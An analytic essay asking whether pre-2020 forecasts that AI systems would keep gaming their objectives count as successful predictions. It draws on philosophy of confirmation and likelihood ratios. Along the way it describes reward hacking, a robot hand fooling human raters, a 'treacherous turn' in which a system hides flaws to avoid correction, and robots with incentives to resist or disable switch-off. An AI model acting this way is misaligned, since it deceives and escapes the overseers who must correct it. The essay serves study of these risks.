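# Would specification gaming persist in capable AI systems? The rival predictions made before 2020 and what happened

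## What specification gaming is, and why a successful prediction needs a rival

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the objective its designers wrote down but defeats the purpose they had in mind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview for the AI company DeepMind, compares it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and earns marks for the right answers without learning anything. The researchers had by then collected around 60 examples from artificial systems.

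Specification gaming has drawn attention outside engineering because people disagree about what it is evidence for. Before 2020, several writers on the dangers of AI argued that gaming would persist as systems became more capable. Their wider view, called AI risk theory here, is that capable systems will by default pursue imperfectly specified objectives in ways that harm people, possibly catastrophically. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, also game their objectives, and holders of the view now count this as a successful prediction. How impressive the prediction was depends on what sceptics and working machine learning researchers expected. If they also expected gaming to persist, the result does not support AI risk theory over their views.

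### A boat race in 2016

Most of the early cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. An agent is a program that takes actions in some environment, such as a game, and receives numerical rewards. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to try to make the expected total reward as large as possible. The designers' wishes affect this objective only through the rewards and the environment they chose.

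OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an example from CoastRunners, a boat racing game. OpenAI had begun running experiments with Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents, and CoastRunners was one of the games it used. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

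Instead of racing, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The algorithm had worked correctly. The fault lay in the score, which was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn, and note that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, each position on the course has a number Φ, such as the distance covered so far, and each move earns the agent Φ(new position) − Φ(old position), ignoring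 any discounting of later rewards. These rewards add up to zero on a closed loop, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners gave points whether or not the boat had been there before, so every lap of the lagoon earned a positive total.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper that cites the boat example in its opening lines, gives a general result about pairs of reward functions, one the proxy and the other the true objective. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy total lowers the expected true total. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless as an objective. With a restricted set of policies, such as a finite one, non-trivial unhackable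 pairs do exist. So in theory, almost any proxy can be gamed. The theorem doesn't settle whether training will lead to gaming in practice or how much harm would follow, so people who accept it can still disagree about both.

Whether a behavior counts as gaming also depends on what the designer intended. Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, surprised human experts just as the boat surprised OpenAI, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues place both kinds of surprise on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The CoastRunners case is unusually clear because OpenAI published the assumption that failed. In other cases, readers have to work out what the designer wanted, and they may disagree about whether the behavior was gaming.

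### Where the reward comes from

OpenAI took the CoastRunners reward from the game itself, but designers can also go wrong when they write their own. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. A better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

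Human-feedback training avoids writing the conditions down. People rate or compare samples of what the system does, since recognising a good result is often easier than defining one. Their judgements are slow and expensive, so engineers usually train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate them. This model then supplies the reward for millions of further attempts. OpenAI listed human feedback among its possible remedies for CoastRunners, along with learning from demonstrations and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but added that these methods might have shortcomings.

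One of those shortcomings appeared within a year. A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements to grasp an object, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping. In human-feedback training, the proxy is the reward model's estimate of what people would approve of. Both that estimate and their actual approval can differ from what they want. The reward model may also generalise badly to behaviour unlike anything the raters saw. Engineers can collect more feedback to correct it, so exploits and corrections can keep following one another.

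An automatically checked task is a training or test task that a program scores, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests or doing a calculation with a known answer. Scoring is cheap and consistent because it needs no human rater, and a persuasive answer can't sway it. But the tests are still a proxy for the intended task. If the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the checker tries five particular lists, a program that stores those five sorted lists and returns the right one each time gets full marks even though it cannot sort. In language models, which now learn from both human feedback and automatic checks, such behaviour is usually called reward hacking, meaning specification gaming of the reward signal or of the grader used in training or testing.

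### Three things "it persists" can mean

The forecast "specification gaming will persist" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about whether it came true depends on which meaning is intended. It can mean that gaming will appear again in new kinds of system (recurrence), that it will not decrease merely because systems become more capable (persistence with scale), or that it will survive deliberate efforts to remove it, if only in less visible forms (persistence under repair).

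A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. A firm builds a game player, then a warehouse controller, then a coding assistant. It trains a small and a large version of each with the same grader, and counts how many of 1,000 tasks each version games. Engineers then rewrite the grader and retrain the large version. Inspectors read all of its work by hand to catch anything the grader missed.

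| System | Small version | Large version | Large version after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game player | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| Warehouse controller | 250 | 90 | 0 |
| Coding assistant | 200 | 60 | 0 |

Gaming appeared in each new kind of system at this firm, which would give someone collecting anecdotes three good examples. But each time, the larger version gamed less than the smaller one under the same grader, which is the opposite of persistence with scale, and a competent repair ended the problem. The table therefore fits the prediction that gaming is a passing fault of weak systems and careless graders. If the last column instead showed that the grader reported no gaming while inspectors still found 40 cases per system, the table would show that gaming persisted after repair and had only become harder to see.

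First principles don't settle whether larger systems should game their specifications more or less. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. But a stronger system can also do a task honestly when a weaker one could score only by cheating. A list of incidents doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out the cases without gaming and seldom compares a small and a large system under the same grader.

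### Prediction, accommodation and three kinds of novelty

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much credit a theory earns by predicting something. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Eric Christian Barnes's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an older usage in which a prediction is an empirical consequence that nobody had verified when the theorist constructed the theory, and an accommodation is one that somebody had. Predictivism holds that the same evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it.

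Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines someone who has inherited money and must choose between two financial advisers. Both have detailed explanations of how various investments moved over the past five years, but one gave the explanation before the five years and the other after. Many people would hire the one who gave it before. Patrick Maher's coin example, which the encyclopedia entry also covers, gives a reason. One person watches 99 tosses of a fair coin, recites them, and guesses the hundredth. Another calls all hundred beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now assert the same sequence, but only the second has given anyone grounds for trusting the last call. The chance of calling 99 fair tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so a reliable method is a better explanation, however improbable it seemed at the start.

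Not everybody gives successful predictions special weight. John Stuart Mill thought they were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that the timing itself adds nothing, because people who propose a hypothesis before the data usually have some other ground for it, and that ground is what supports the hypothesis. Evidence that a hypothesis was built to fit can also be excellent evidence. Deborah Mayo's example is a teacher who averages her students' test scores and announces the result. She built that "hypothesis" entirely from the data, and the data could hardly support it better. A weaker position survives these objections, which is that a successful prediction is a symptom of something else that matters, for example that the theorist did not bend the theory to fit. Roger White calls this weak version uncontroversial. It gives some weight to a statement about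 gaming made before 2020, since nobody could have adjusted it then to match the language models of 2025.

How much standing depends on what it takes for a prediction to be novel, and philosophers have proposed three main answers.

On the temporal account, evidence is novel for a theory if nobody knew of it when the theory was proposed. Philosophers largely abandoned this as a general rule because of cases like Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had long known that the orbit shifts in a way that Newtonian physics gets wrong, and Einstein's general relativity got it right. Hardly anyone thinks the shift gave his theory no support just because it was already known.

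The heuristic account, also called use-novelty, instead requires that the theorist did not use the evidence in building the theory. It correctly counts Mercury's orbit as support for Einstein's theory, because he did not build the theory to fit the orbit. But the strength of the evidence then seems to depend on how the theorist arrived at the theory. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same fact might support it only when one of them proposes it.

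Alan Musgrave objected to that in *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974). The account he preferred came from the school of Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, and its idea was already present in Popper's remark that "confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". On Musgrave's account, a correct consequence of a theory has theoretical novelty if the best available rival does not also entail it. Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity, regardless of when it was observed, because classical physics gets it wrong.

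Pre-2020 predictions of gaming by language models pass the first two tests. The systems did not exist in anything like their present form, so nobody could have known the facts or built a theory on them. The same is not true of game-playing agents, because a boat circling in a lagoon was already a known result after December 2016. The difficulty is theoretical novelty, which depends on what rival theories predicted and so cannot be judged by examining AI risk theory alone.

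Theoretical novelty also has critics. Barnes dismisses it as an account of predictivism because it makes the doctrine trivially true, as evidence obviously counts for more when no competing theory explains it. Worrall, in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), thinks Musgrave's rule gets particular cases wrong. Newton's physics and Einstein's both account naturally for the precession of the equinoxes, the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Under Musgrave's rule, the wobble cannot confirm general relativity, because Newton's theory also entails it. It also stops confirming Newton's theory once general relativity exists, although nothing about Newton's theory or the Earth has changed. Worrall concludes that the evidence supports both theories and so cannot help us choose between them.

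Worrall and Musgrave disagree about whether shared evidence supports a theory taken by itself. This matters less for the question of gaming because they agree that such evidence gives no reason to prefer the theory to a rival that accounts for it equally well. Gaming in language models may support AI risk theory taken by itself, but whether it supports that theory over the alternatives depends on whether they also led people to expect gaming. Barnes's complaint of triviality is fair as philosophy, but what the alternatives led people to expect in this case is a factual question, and far from trivial.

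### The spot in the middle of the shadow

The best-known case in which rivals expected a different result comes from optics. In 1818, when most physicists believed that light consists of particles, Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition of the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a memoir on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, which treated light as a wave. According to Physics World, supporters of the particle theory dominated the committee. One of them, Siméon-Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a spot at its centre as bright as if the disc were not there. Poisson thought this showed the wave theory was wrong, but when François Arago, another member of the Academy, did the experiment, he found the spot.

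Leconte (2004), in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, reconstructs Fresnel's short proof of why a wave theory has this odd consequence. Fresnel divided the part of the wave that passes outside the disc into rings of equal area, so that light from each ring reaches the centre of the shadow half a wavelength out of step with light from the next. Half of each ring's contribution then cancels against the ring inside it, and half against the ring outside. The outermost ring has no neighbour outside it, but its light arrives at such a slant that Fresnel counted it as nothing. The innermost ring, at the edge of the disc, has no neighbour inside it, so half its contribution remains and lights the centre. With the disc removed, the same sum applies to a different innermost ring of the same area, so the centre is equally bright.

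Later retellings have embellished the story. According to the Académie des sciences, some historians doubt that the spot converted many of the Academy's members to the wave theory. Leconte, following Worrall, allows that it may have carried little weight at the time. These doubts concern how the physicists reacted and don't affect the logic of the test. The spot followed from the wave theory, and a leading opponent had gone on record before the test calling it absurd.

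That record matters because people can adjust a theory to fit awkward results. Worrall describes how defenders of the particle theory of light did this. Some proposed a "diffracting force" that acted on particles as they passed the edge of an object, and others suggested that the fringes of light and dark were an effect of the eye. With enough adjustable terms in the formula for the force, a particle theorist could in principle have matched any measured pattern. If nobody had written down what the particle theory implied for the disc, a later defender might have claimed that it predicted the bright spot. Every side of the debate about gaming faces the same temptation. Once the results are in, people can remember having expected gaming all along, or having expected it only in systems that don't exist yet.

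### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a compact way to say how far a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses. Let E be the evidence and H₁ and H₂ the hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the hypotheses after seeing E equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. The members of one school, the likelihoodists, hold that such comparisons are all a statistician should report, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains. One need not go that far to use the formula.

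If two views of AI, A and B, both make it 90 percent likely that language models game their objectives, then observing such gaming gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A reader who favoured A by three to one should still favour it by three to one. Both camps may be right to say that they predicted the gaming, but it gives no reason to prefer either view. If B instead makes gaming only 10 percent likely, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a reader who started at even odds should now favour A by nine to one.

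Adding more cases does not strengthen evidence of the first kind. A thousand incidents with a likelihood ratio of 1 each have a combined ratio of 1. If the ratio is slightly above 1, say 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, enough incidents would eventually favor one view strongly if each were independent of the others, but incidents of gaming are not. After the first few, holders of both views expect more, so the next one does not change anyone's mind.

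A rival theory may also make no prediction. Musgrave's rule counts evidence as novel whether the rival contradicts it or has no bearing on it, but the two cases don't support A equally. If B leaves the matter open, so that gaming is as likely as not, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which mildly favors A. The ratio was nine to one when B contradicted the evidence. Counting the lack of a prediction as a wrong prediction is an easy way to exaggerate a success.

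Holders of B might reply that their view, properly understood, always implied gaming. An argument from Colin Howson, a philosopher who rejects strong predictivism, shows why this doesn't help them. B can be split into two versions, one on which gaming is certain and one on which it never happens, each with half of B's initial probability. The first version gives the observed gaming a probability of 1.0, against A's 0.9, but it started out half as probable as B as a whole. If A and B began at even odds, the comparison therefore still comes to 1.8 to 1 in favour of A. Adjusting a view afterwards to fit the evidence lowers its initial probability, which cancels the gain in fit.

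Before assigning any probabilities, we have to choose the rival prediction and the evidence, E. Almost any forecast looks good beside a poor enough rival, which is why Musgrave specified the best available one. The choice of E matters because two views may give the same probability to specification gaming recurring but very different probabilities to it persisting after attempts to fix it. In that case, a long list of new incidents does not help a reader decide between the views, but a single careful study of an attempted fix helps a good deal.

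### When an old statement counts as a rival prediction

Few people who wrote about specification gaming before 2020 had reason to state their expectations as probabilities. Readers therefore have to judge from essays, interviews and papers how probable those writers' views made what happened later. Four tests keep this judgement fair, and they apply equally to AI risk theory and to its critics.

A statement counts as a prediction only if it is dated before the evidence. Someone who explained in 2025 that gaming was a predictable nuisance may be right, but they were explaining a known fact, and we can't infer from the explanation what they would have forecast in 2017. Dates also let us judge what was already common knowledge. A 2015 warning that learning systems exploit badly designed scores is more informative than the same warning from 2019, after lists of such cases had circulated.

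The author must have said which systems the statement covers. "A machine clever enough to take over the world would understand what we meant" is a claim only about machines that clever, so a coding assistant that cheats on its tests in 2025 does not refute it. But if the author never said how clever is clever enough, defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying the system wasn't clever enough. The statement then can't be refuted, and it can't count as a successful prediction either.

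The statement also has to follow from the view. If a sceptic about AI risk said that reward design would improve, and could have dropped the remark without changing any other belief, its failure would count against the sceptic's judgement about engineering but not against the scepticism. Poisson's expectation of a dark centre did follow from his view, because a particle theorist needed an extra assumption to avoid it. One way to check is to ask what a defender would have to add to the view to make the opposite outcome unsurprising.

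Finally, the statement has to rule something out. Popper complained that followers of Freud could explain both a man who jumps into the water to save a child and a man who lets the child drown. "There will be problems with objectives, and engineers will work on them" has the same defect, since no record of gaming would contradict it. Someone who wrote in 2017 that "once engineers train systems on human judgements, they will stop finding cases like the boat" would have taken a real risk, because a single well-documented case in a system trained that way would have proved the prediction wrong.

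## What AI risk theory predicted before 2020

Years before language models could work as agents, AI risk theorists argued that gaming would persist. They reasoned that designers write objectives that omit some of what people care about, and that a system optimising such an objective tends to push the omitted things to extreme values. Stronger optimisers find more of these solutions, including ones the designers never thought of. Gaming should therefore continue as systems improve, unless the designers get the objective right. Each step of this argument needs support, and the theorists who helped develop it did not all make the same forecast.

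### From an omitted variable to an extreme outcome

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, considered what happens when an objective mentions only some of the variables that the outcome depends on. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a November 2014 comment on Edge.org, he wrote that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

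The smallest example has two variables. A factory controller divides 100 machine-hours a week between production, x, and maintenance, y, so that x + y = 100. The owner needs both and values a week at x × y, but she has told the controller to maximise production, so its objective includes x and not y. The factory starts with 30 hours of production and 70 of maintenance. In the table, a stronger controller is one that can find ways to move more hours from maintenance to production.

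| Hours the controller can move | Production (x), the score | Maintenance (y) | Value to the owner (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises in every row, so an owner who watches only the score sees steady improvement. The value to her rises at first, because the factory was doing too much maintenance, and then falls to nothing. Maintenance ends at its lowest possible value because each hour of it takes an hour away from production and the objective gives it no weight.

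The example depends on x and y competing for the same hours. If a separate crew did the maintenance, the controller could raise production to 100 and leave the crew alone. The example also depends on the controller maximising. If the owner had ordered exactly 50 hours of production, even the strongest controller would have stopped there. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, makes a similar point. It calls Russell's claim "not immediately obvious" and says the claim is likely to hold when maximising drives variables to unusual values, but might not when they need only reach plausible ones. As its title indicates, the post also treats some optimisation without a maximum as dangerous. Russell's word "often" allows for these exceptions, so his claim is best read as a tendency.

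Designers omit things they care about partly because, as Russell argued, human values are very difficult to pin down. They also omit things they can't measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose camera shows it only part of the office. If the designers therefore reward it for seeing few messes, it can earn full reward by closing its eyes. If they notice that good cleaning uses up bleach at a steady rate and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

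### Why stronger systems might game more

Omitted variables alone would explain why gaming happens, but not why it should persist as systems improve. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it should. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, considers a program that learns to play video games from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that interest the programmers. A better learner is more likely to find the glitch, so improving the learner can make it worse at the game as the programmers understand it. Engineers cannot simply remove the skill responsible, because the ability to find solutions nobody thought of is what makes learning systems attractive.

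Amodei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analogy with software bugs. They argued that a more complicated agent, with more strategies open to it, is more likely to have a workable hack among them, just as a more complicated program is more likely to contain a bug. As a rough illustration, suppose each strategy has one chance in 10,000 of being an exploit, independently of the others. A system that tries 1,000 strategies then has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one exploit, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. With 100,000 strategies, the chance is above 99.99 percent.

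But a system that tries more strategies also finds more honest ones, and training reinforces whichever scores higher. In the boat race, circling the lagoon scored higher than racing, so a better search for points led away from the finish line. In a coding task that gives full marks for passing its tests, however, a program that does the task properly already gets the highest possible score, so a shortcut can at most tie with it. The argument that specification gaming grows with capability is therefore strong where scores are open-ended or honest success is out of reach, and much weaker where a capable system can earn full marks honestly.

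The conclusion doesn't apply if the objective is right, but Russell doubted that anyone could get it right by adding rules. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he compared devising enforceable restrictions on behaviour to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He proposed that instead of having a fixed objective, a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from people's choices. Switching off such a machine serves its aim, because a person does so to prevent something people don't want. So Russell predicted trouble for machines that optimise a fixed objective, and he expected his alternative design to avoid it, at least in simple cases.

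### What the writers put on record

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Russell quotes, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He was advising designers and did not predict how often they would get the purpose wrong.

Russell also drew on *The basic AI drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, though this is hardly a prediction of gaming. Omohundro gave a talk on the paper that March and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a chess robot, which is an omitted-variable case in Russell's sense. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because all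 of this helps it play more chess and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

Omohundro discussed gaming itself as "wireheading", named after the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. If a chess robot's goal is to maximise a number in an internal register, it can increase the number without playing chess. If the goal refers to what its designers want to happen in the world, Omohundro said, "you don't have that problem". He expected almost all systems to protect the devices that measure their success from corruption. His statement has a definite date, and it rules out a powerful machine that calmly lets its owner unplug it. But it covers only "sufficiently powerful" systems, and he did not say how powerful. A language model that tampers with its own grader fits his warning about badly formulated goals but does not support his main thesis.

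Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came closer in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a superintelligent system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but violates the intentions of the people who set it. Told to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, even if it knew that nobody had meant this. Bostrom's claim follows directly from his wider view, and a superintelligence that did what people meant by a goal, rather than what they literally said, would count against it. However, the claim is about machines that far exceed people in nearly every field, so a coding assistant that cheats on its tests in 2025 is an example of the idea but not a test of it.

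Russell set no such threshold. In his full comment, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, he says that people will need to solve the problem even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate among humans. His claim covers a warehouse controller as well as a superintelligence. But he said only "often", without giving a rate, and did not say whether the problem would grow. Contradicting him would take a long run of strong optimisers that left the omitted variables alone.

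Amodei and colleagues made the clearest forecast in June 2016, six months before OpenAI published the boat race. They had gathered cases from several fields, including a circuit that a genetic algorithm evolved to keep time but that instead worked as a radio, picking up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. From the spread of such cases they inferred that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem, "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They already knew of agents that exploited glitches to win video games, so the new part of their forecast was the predicted increase. They had in mind chiefly reinforcement learning agents and systems that learn from labelled examples, but thought similar issues likely in other kinds of system.

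The forecast is hard to test because it joins agents and environments in one phrase. If engineers build larger models and also give them harder, more open-ended jobs, gaming could become more common because of the jobs, even if each larger model gamed less than its predecessor on any given job. The forecast would then have come true, but the claim that gaming persists with scale would still be false.

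Amodei and colleagues also described and rejected the opposing view that cases of reward hacking have little in common, that each one shows the designer's incompetence, and that the remedy is to choose a better objective. They replied that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe. Their account shows that the disagreement existed in 2016, but it comes from critics of the view, so it isn't a dated statement by someone who held it.

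Taylor and colleagues wrote that "smarter systems can better find loopholes in training procedures and test regimes", a weak prediction because it only says what such systems can do. They predicted more firmly that as systems gain in capability, it *will* become harder to design training and tests that reliably align them with the intended goals. That prediction would have been proved wrong if this had become steadily easier over a decade.

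Jessica Taylor gave a talk on the agenda in the same year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She said that edge cases, such as a toxic sandwich that technically counts as a sandwich, were "likely to become more common and more hazardous" as systems searched wider spaces of solutions. She also discussed a system that writes stories for a human judge to rate. It might plagiarize, because copying can be easier than detecting copies, and a system much smarter than the judge might manipulate or coerce the judge. Taylor presented these as possibilities, not forecasts, but she identified human ratings as something a system could game before OpenAI's simulated hand learned to fool its evaluators.

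### What the theory settles and what it leaves open

Anyone who accepted the argument before 2020 should have expected specification gaming to recur, because new systems bring new proxies, and to persist with scale, because stronger optimisers find more exploits. Support for the second prediction comes almost entirely from the 2016 documents. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about very powerful machines and said little about the stages leading up to them.

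None of these writers predicted how often systems would game their specifications. A rate of one task in ten and a rate of one in ten thousand both fit what they wrote, though the difference would matter greatly to users. They also did not try to predict particular exploits. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes a passage saying that one can predict that a superintelligence will pursue aims such as acquiring resources, but not the specific actions it will take to do so. Claiming that AI risk theory predicted a particular trick by a chatbot therefore goes too far.

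Engineers may also be able to fix specification gaming, at least in moderately capable systems. Amodei and colleagues conceded that the problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct them as they arose without much harm. For example, a company whose ad placement system had an obviously broken feedback loop would lose some revenue and replace the system. They also proposed remedies and noted their gaps. Capping total reward removes extreme payoffs but does not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Several different rewards together are harder to hack than one, but a single bad behaviour might still satisfy them all. They thought such measures could reduce the problem, but that fully solving it would be very difficult.

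Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know some discoverable fact or can't come up with some strategy. Such a solution might still work for a while, so ending gaming in a moderately capable model would not refute the theory. The theory would be seriously weakened if the same repair kept working in each more capable successor, or if larger models gamed less and less under an unchanged grader.

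### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's book also describes a "treacherous turn", which makes the theory harder to test. A system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its actual objective once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Taylor and colleagues summarize the reasoning and credit the detailed version to Bostrom and a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Programmers who learn that an objective has a defect will want to repair it, and a system that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires may be aware of this. After the repair, the system would pursue a different objective, and its present one would probably go unachieved. Hiding the defect would therefore serve the present objective better than revealing it.

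Suppose a system gains 10 units, by its own objective, each time it games a task. If the programmers catch it, they replace the objective, and it loses 1,000 units that it would otherwise have collected later. Gaming is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1 percent (10/1,000). A weak system that inspectors would catch one time in five does better by working honestly, and so does a stronger one that they would catch one time in fifty. Once the chance falls below 1 percent, or the system can prevent the replacement, gaming becomes worthwhile. The inspectors would see a long run of good work, then gaming that they could not have predicted from their records.

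Bostrom imagined the same misleading record for a whole industry. Driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents at first, the accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. He warned against drawing that conclusion about a machine able to plan around its overseers.

The theory is therefore compatible with a fall in visible gaming, which makes it less useful for prediction. If theorists count gaming as a success for the theory, and its absence as a sign that systems are biding their time, no record could contradict them, and Popper's objection to the Freudians would apply. Assigning probabilities in advance reduces this problem. A theorist who gave visible gaming in language models a probability of 0.9 gave its absence 0.1, and can't say afterwards that they expected its absence too.

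This idea can explain an absence of gaming in fewer cases than it may seem to, because it applies only to a system whose objective reaches beyond the current task and which can predict what its programmers would do if they found out. The boat in CoastRunners met neither condition, and nobody would have suspected it of strategy if it had raced properly. A system that meets both should also game more when it calculates that nobody will notice, and researchers can look for that difference. Amodei and colleagues suggested trip wires, which are deliberate vulnerabilities that engineers monitor to see whether an agent exploits them. They also noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, leave it alone and do something less obvious. Triggering a trip wire is therefore good evidence of gaming, but leaving it untouched is weaker evidence of honesty the more capable the agent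 is.

### The step from gaming to catastrophe

The prediction of specification gaming uses only part of AI risk theory. It requires objectives that leave things out and optimisers strong enough to exploit the omission. The case for catastrophe needs more. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* summarises Russell's argument as two separate premises. The first is that a system's objective may not match human values, and the second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it with whatever task it has. Theorists call such aims convergent instrumental goals. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) illustrates them with a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Its best plan is to turn all available resources into computers and to eliminate anything that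 might interrupt the calculation, including people.

Even if these premises hold, catastrophe is not guaranteed, since people might notice the damage in time to reverse it. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued that deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objective is risky because the results are unpredictable and may be irreversible.

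Critics have also questioned whether the instrumental goals are as general as Omohundro thought. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his thesis as a forecast, concludes that it needs additional assumptions. The paper compares the thesis with human behaviour, since people should show the same drives if the argument held for any intelligent agent with almost any goal. But people don't maximise expected utility, and they don't often try to become more rational. Financial traders who maximise expected money perhaps come closest, but they do so only at work.

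When a coding assistant writes special cases to pass its tests, it gives up code that really works for better test results. This is evidence that optimisation can sacrifice what an objective omits, but not that the assistant would resist its owner switching it off or that the damage would be irreparable.

The danger that Omohundro described also does not depend on gaming. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor imagined that designers had successfully built a robot whose only goal is to put a sandwich in the room. Making the sandwich in the ordinary way succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and part of the remaining risk is that someone will switch the robot off. A plan that prevents this might succeed 99.9999 percent of the time, so an advanced system could have an incentive to interfere with its operators even when its objective contains no loophole.

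The most specific forecast of gaming came from Amodei and colleagues, who did not base their case on catastrophe. They wrote that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that invoking them can lead to unnecessary speculation. In their paper's introduction, they called AI "likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of reward hacking in generative models, traces the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to their paper.

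## The expectation that gaming was a design fault engineers would fix

Three years after Amodei and colleagues rejected the view that reward hacking merely shows a designer's incompetence, Yann LeCun publicly defended a similar view. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He expected people to notice badly designed objectives and change them, which this report calls the fixable-fault view.

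In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Animals acquired a survival instinct through natural selection and AI systems did not, they wrote, so an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. This argument has little bearing on gaming, since people can also set bad goals. LeCun discussed objectives in the comments under his Facebook post about the article, in a thread that included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, and Stuart Russell. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

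### The coffee robot and the safeguard term

Russell proposed a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 percent. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it does nothing to the person and 1 if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press it, although nobody gave the robot hostility or a wish to survive.

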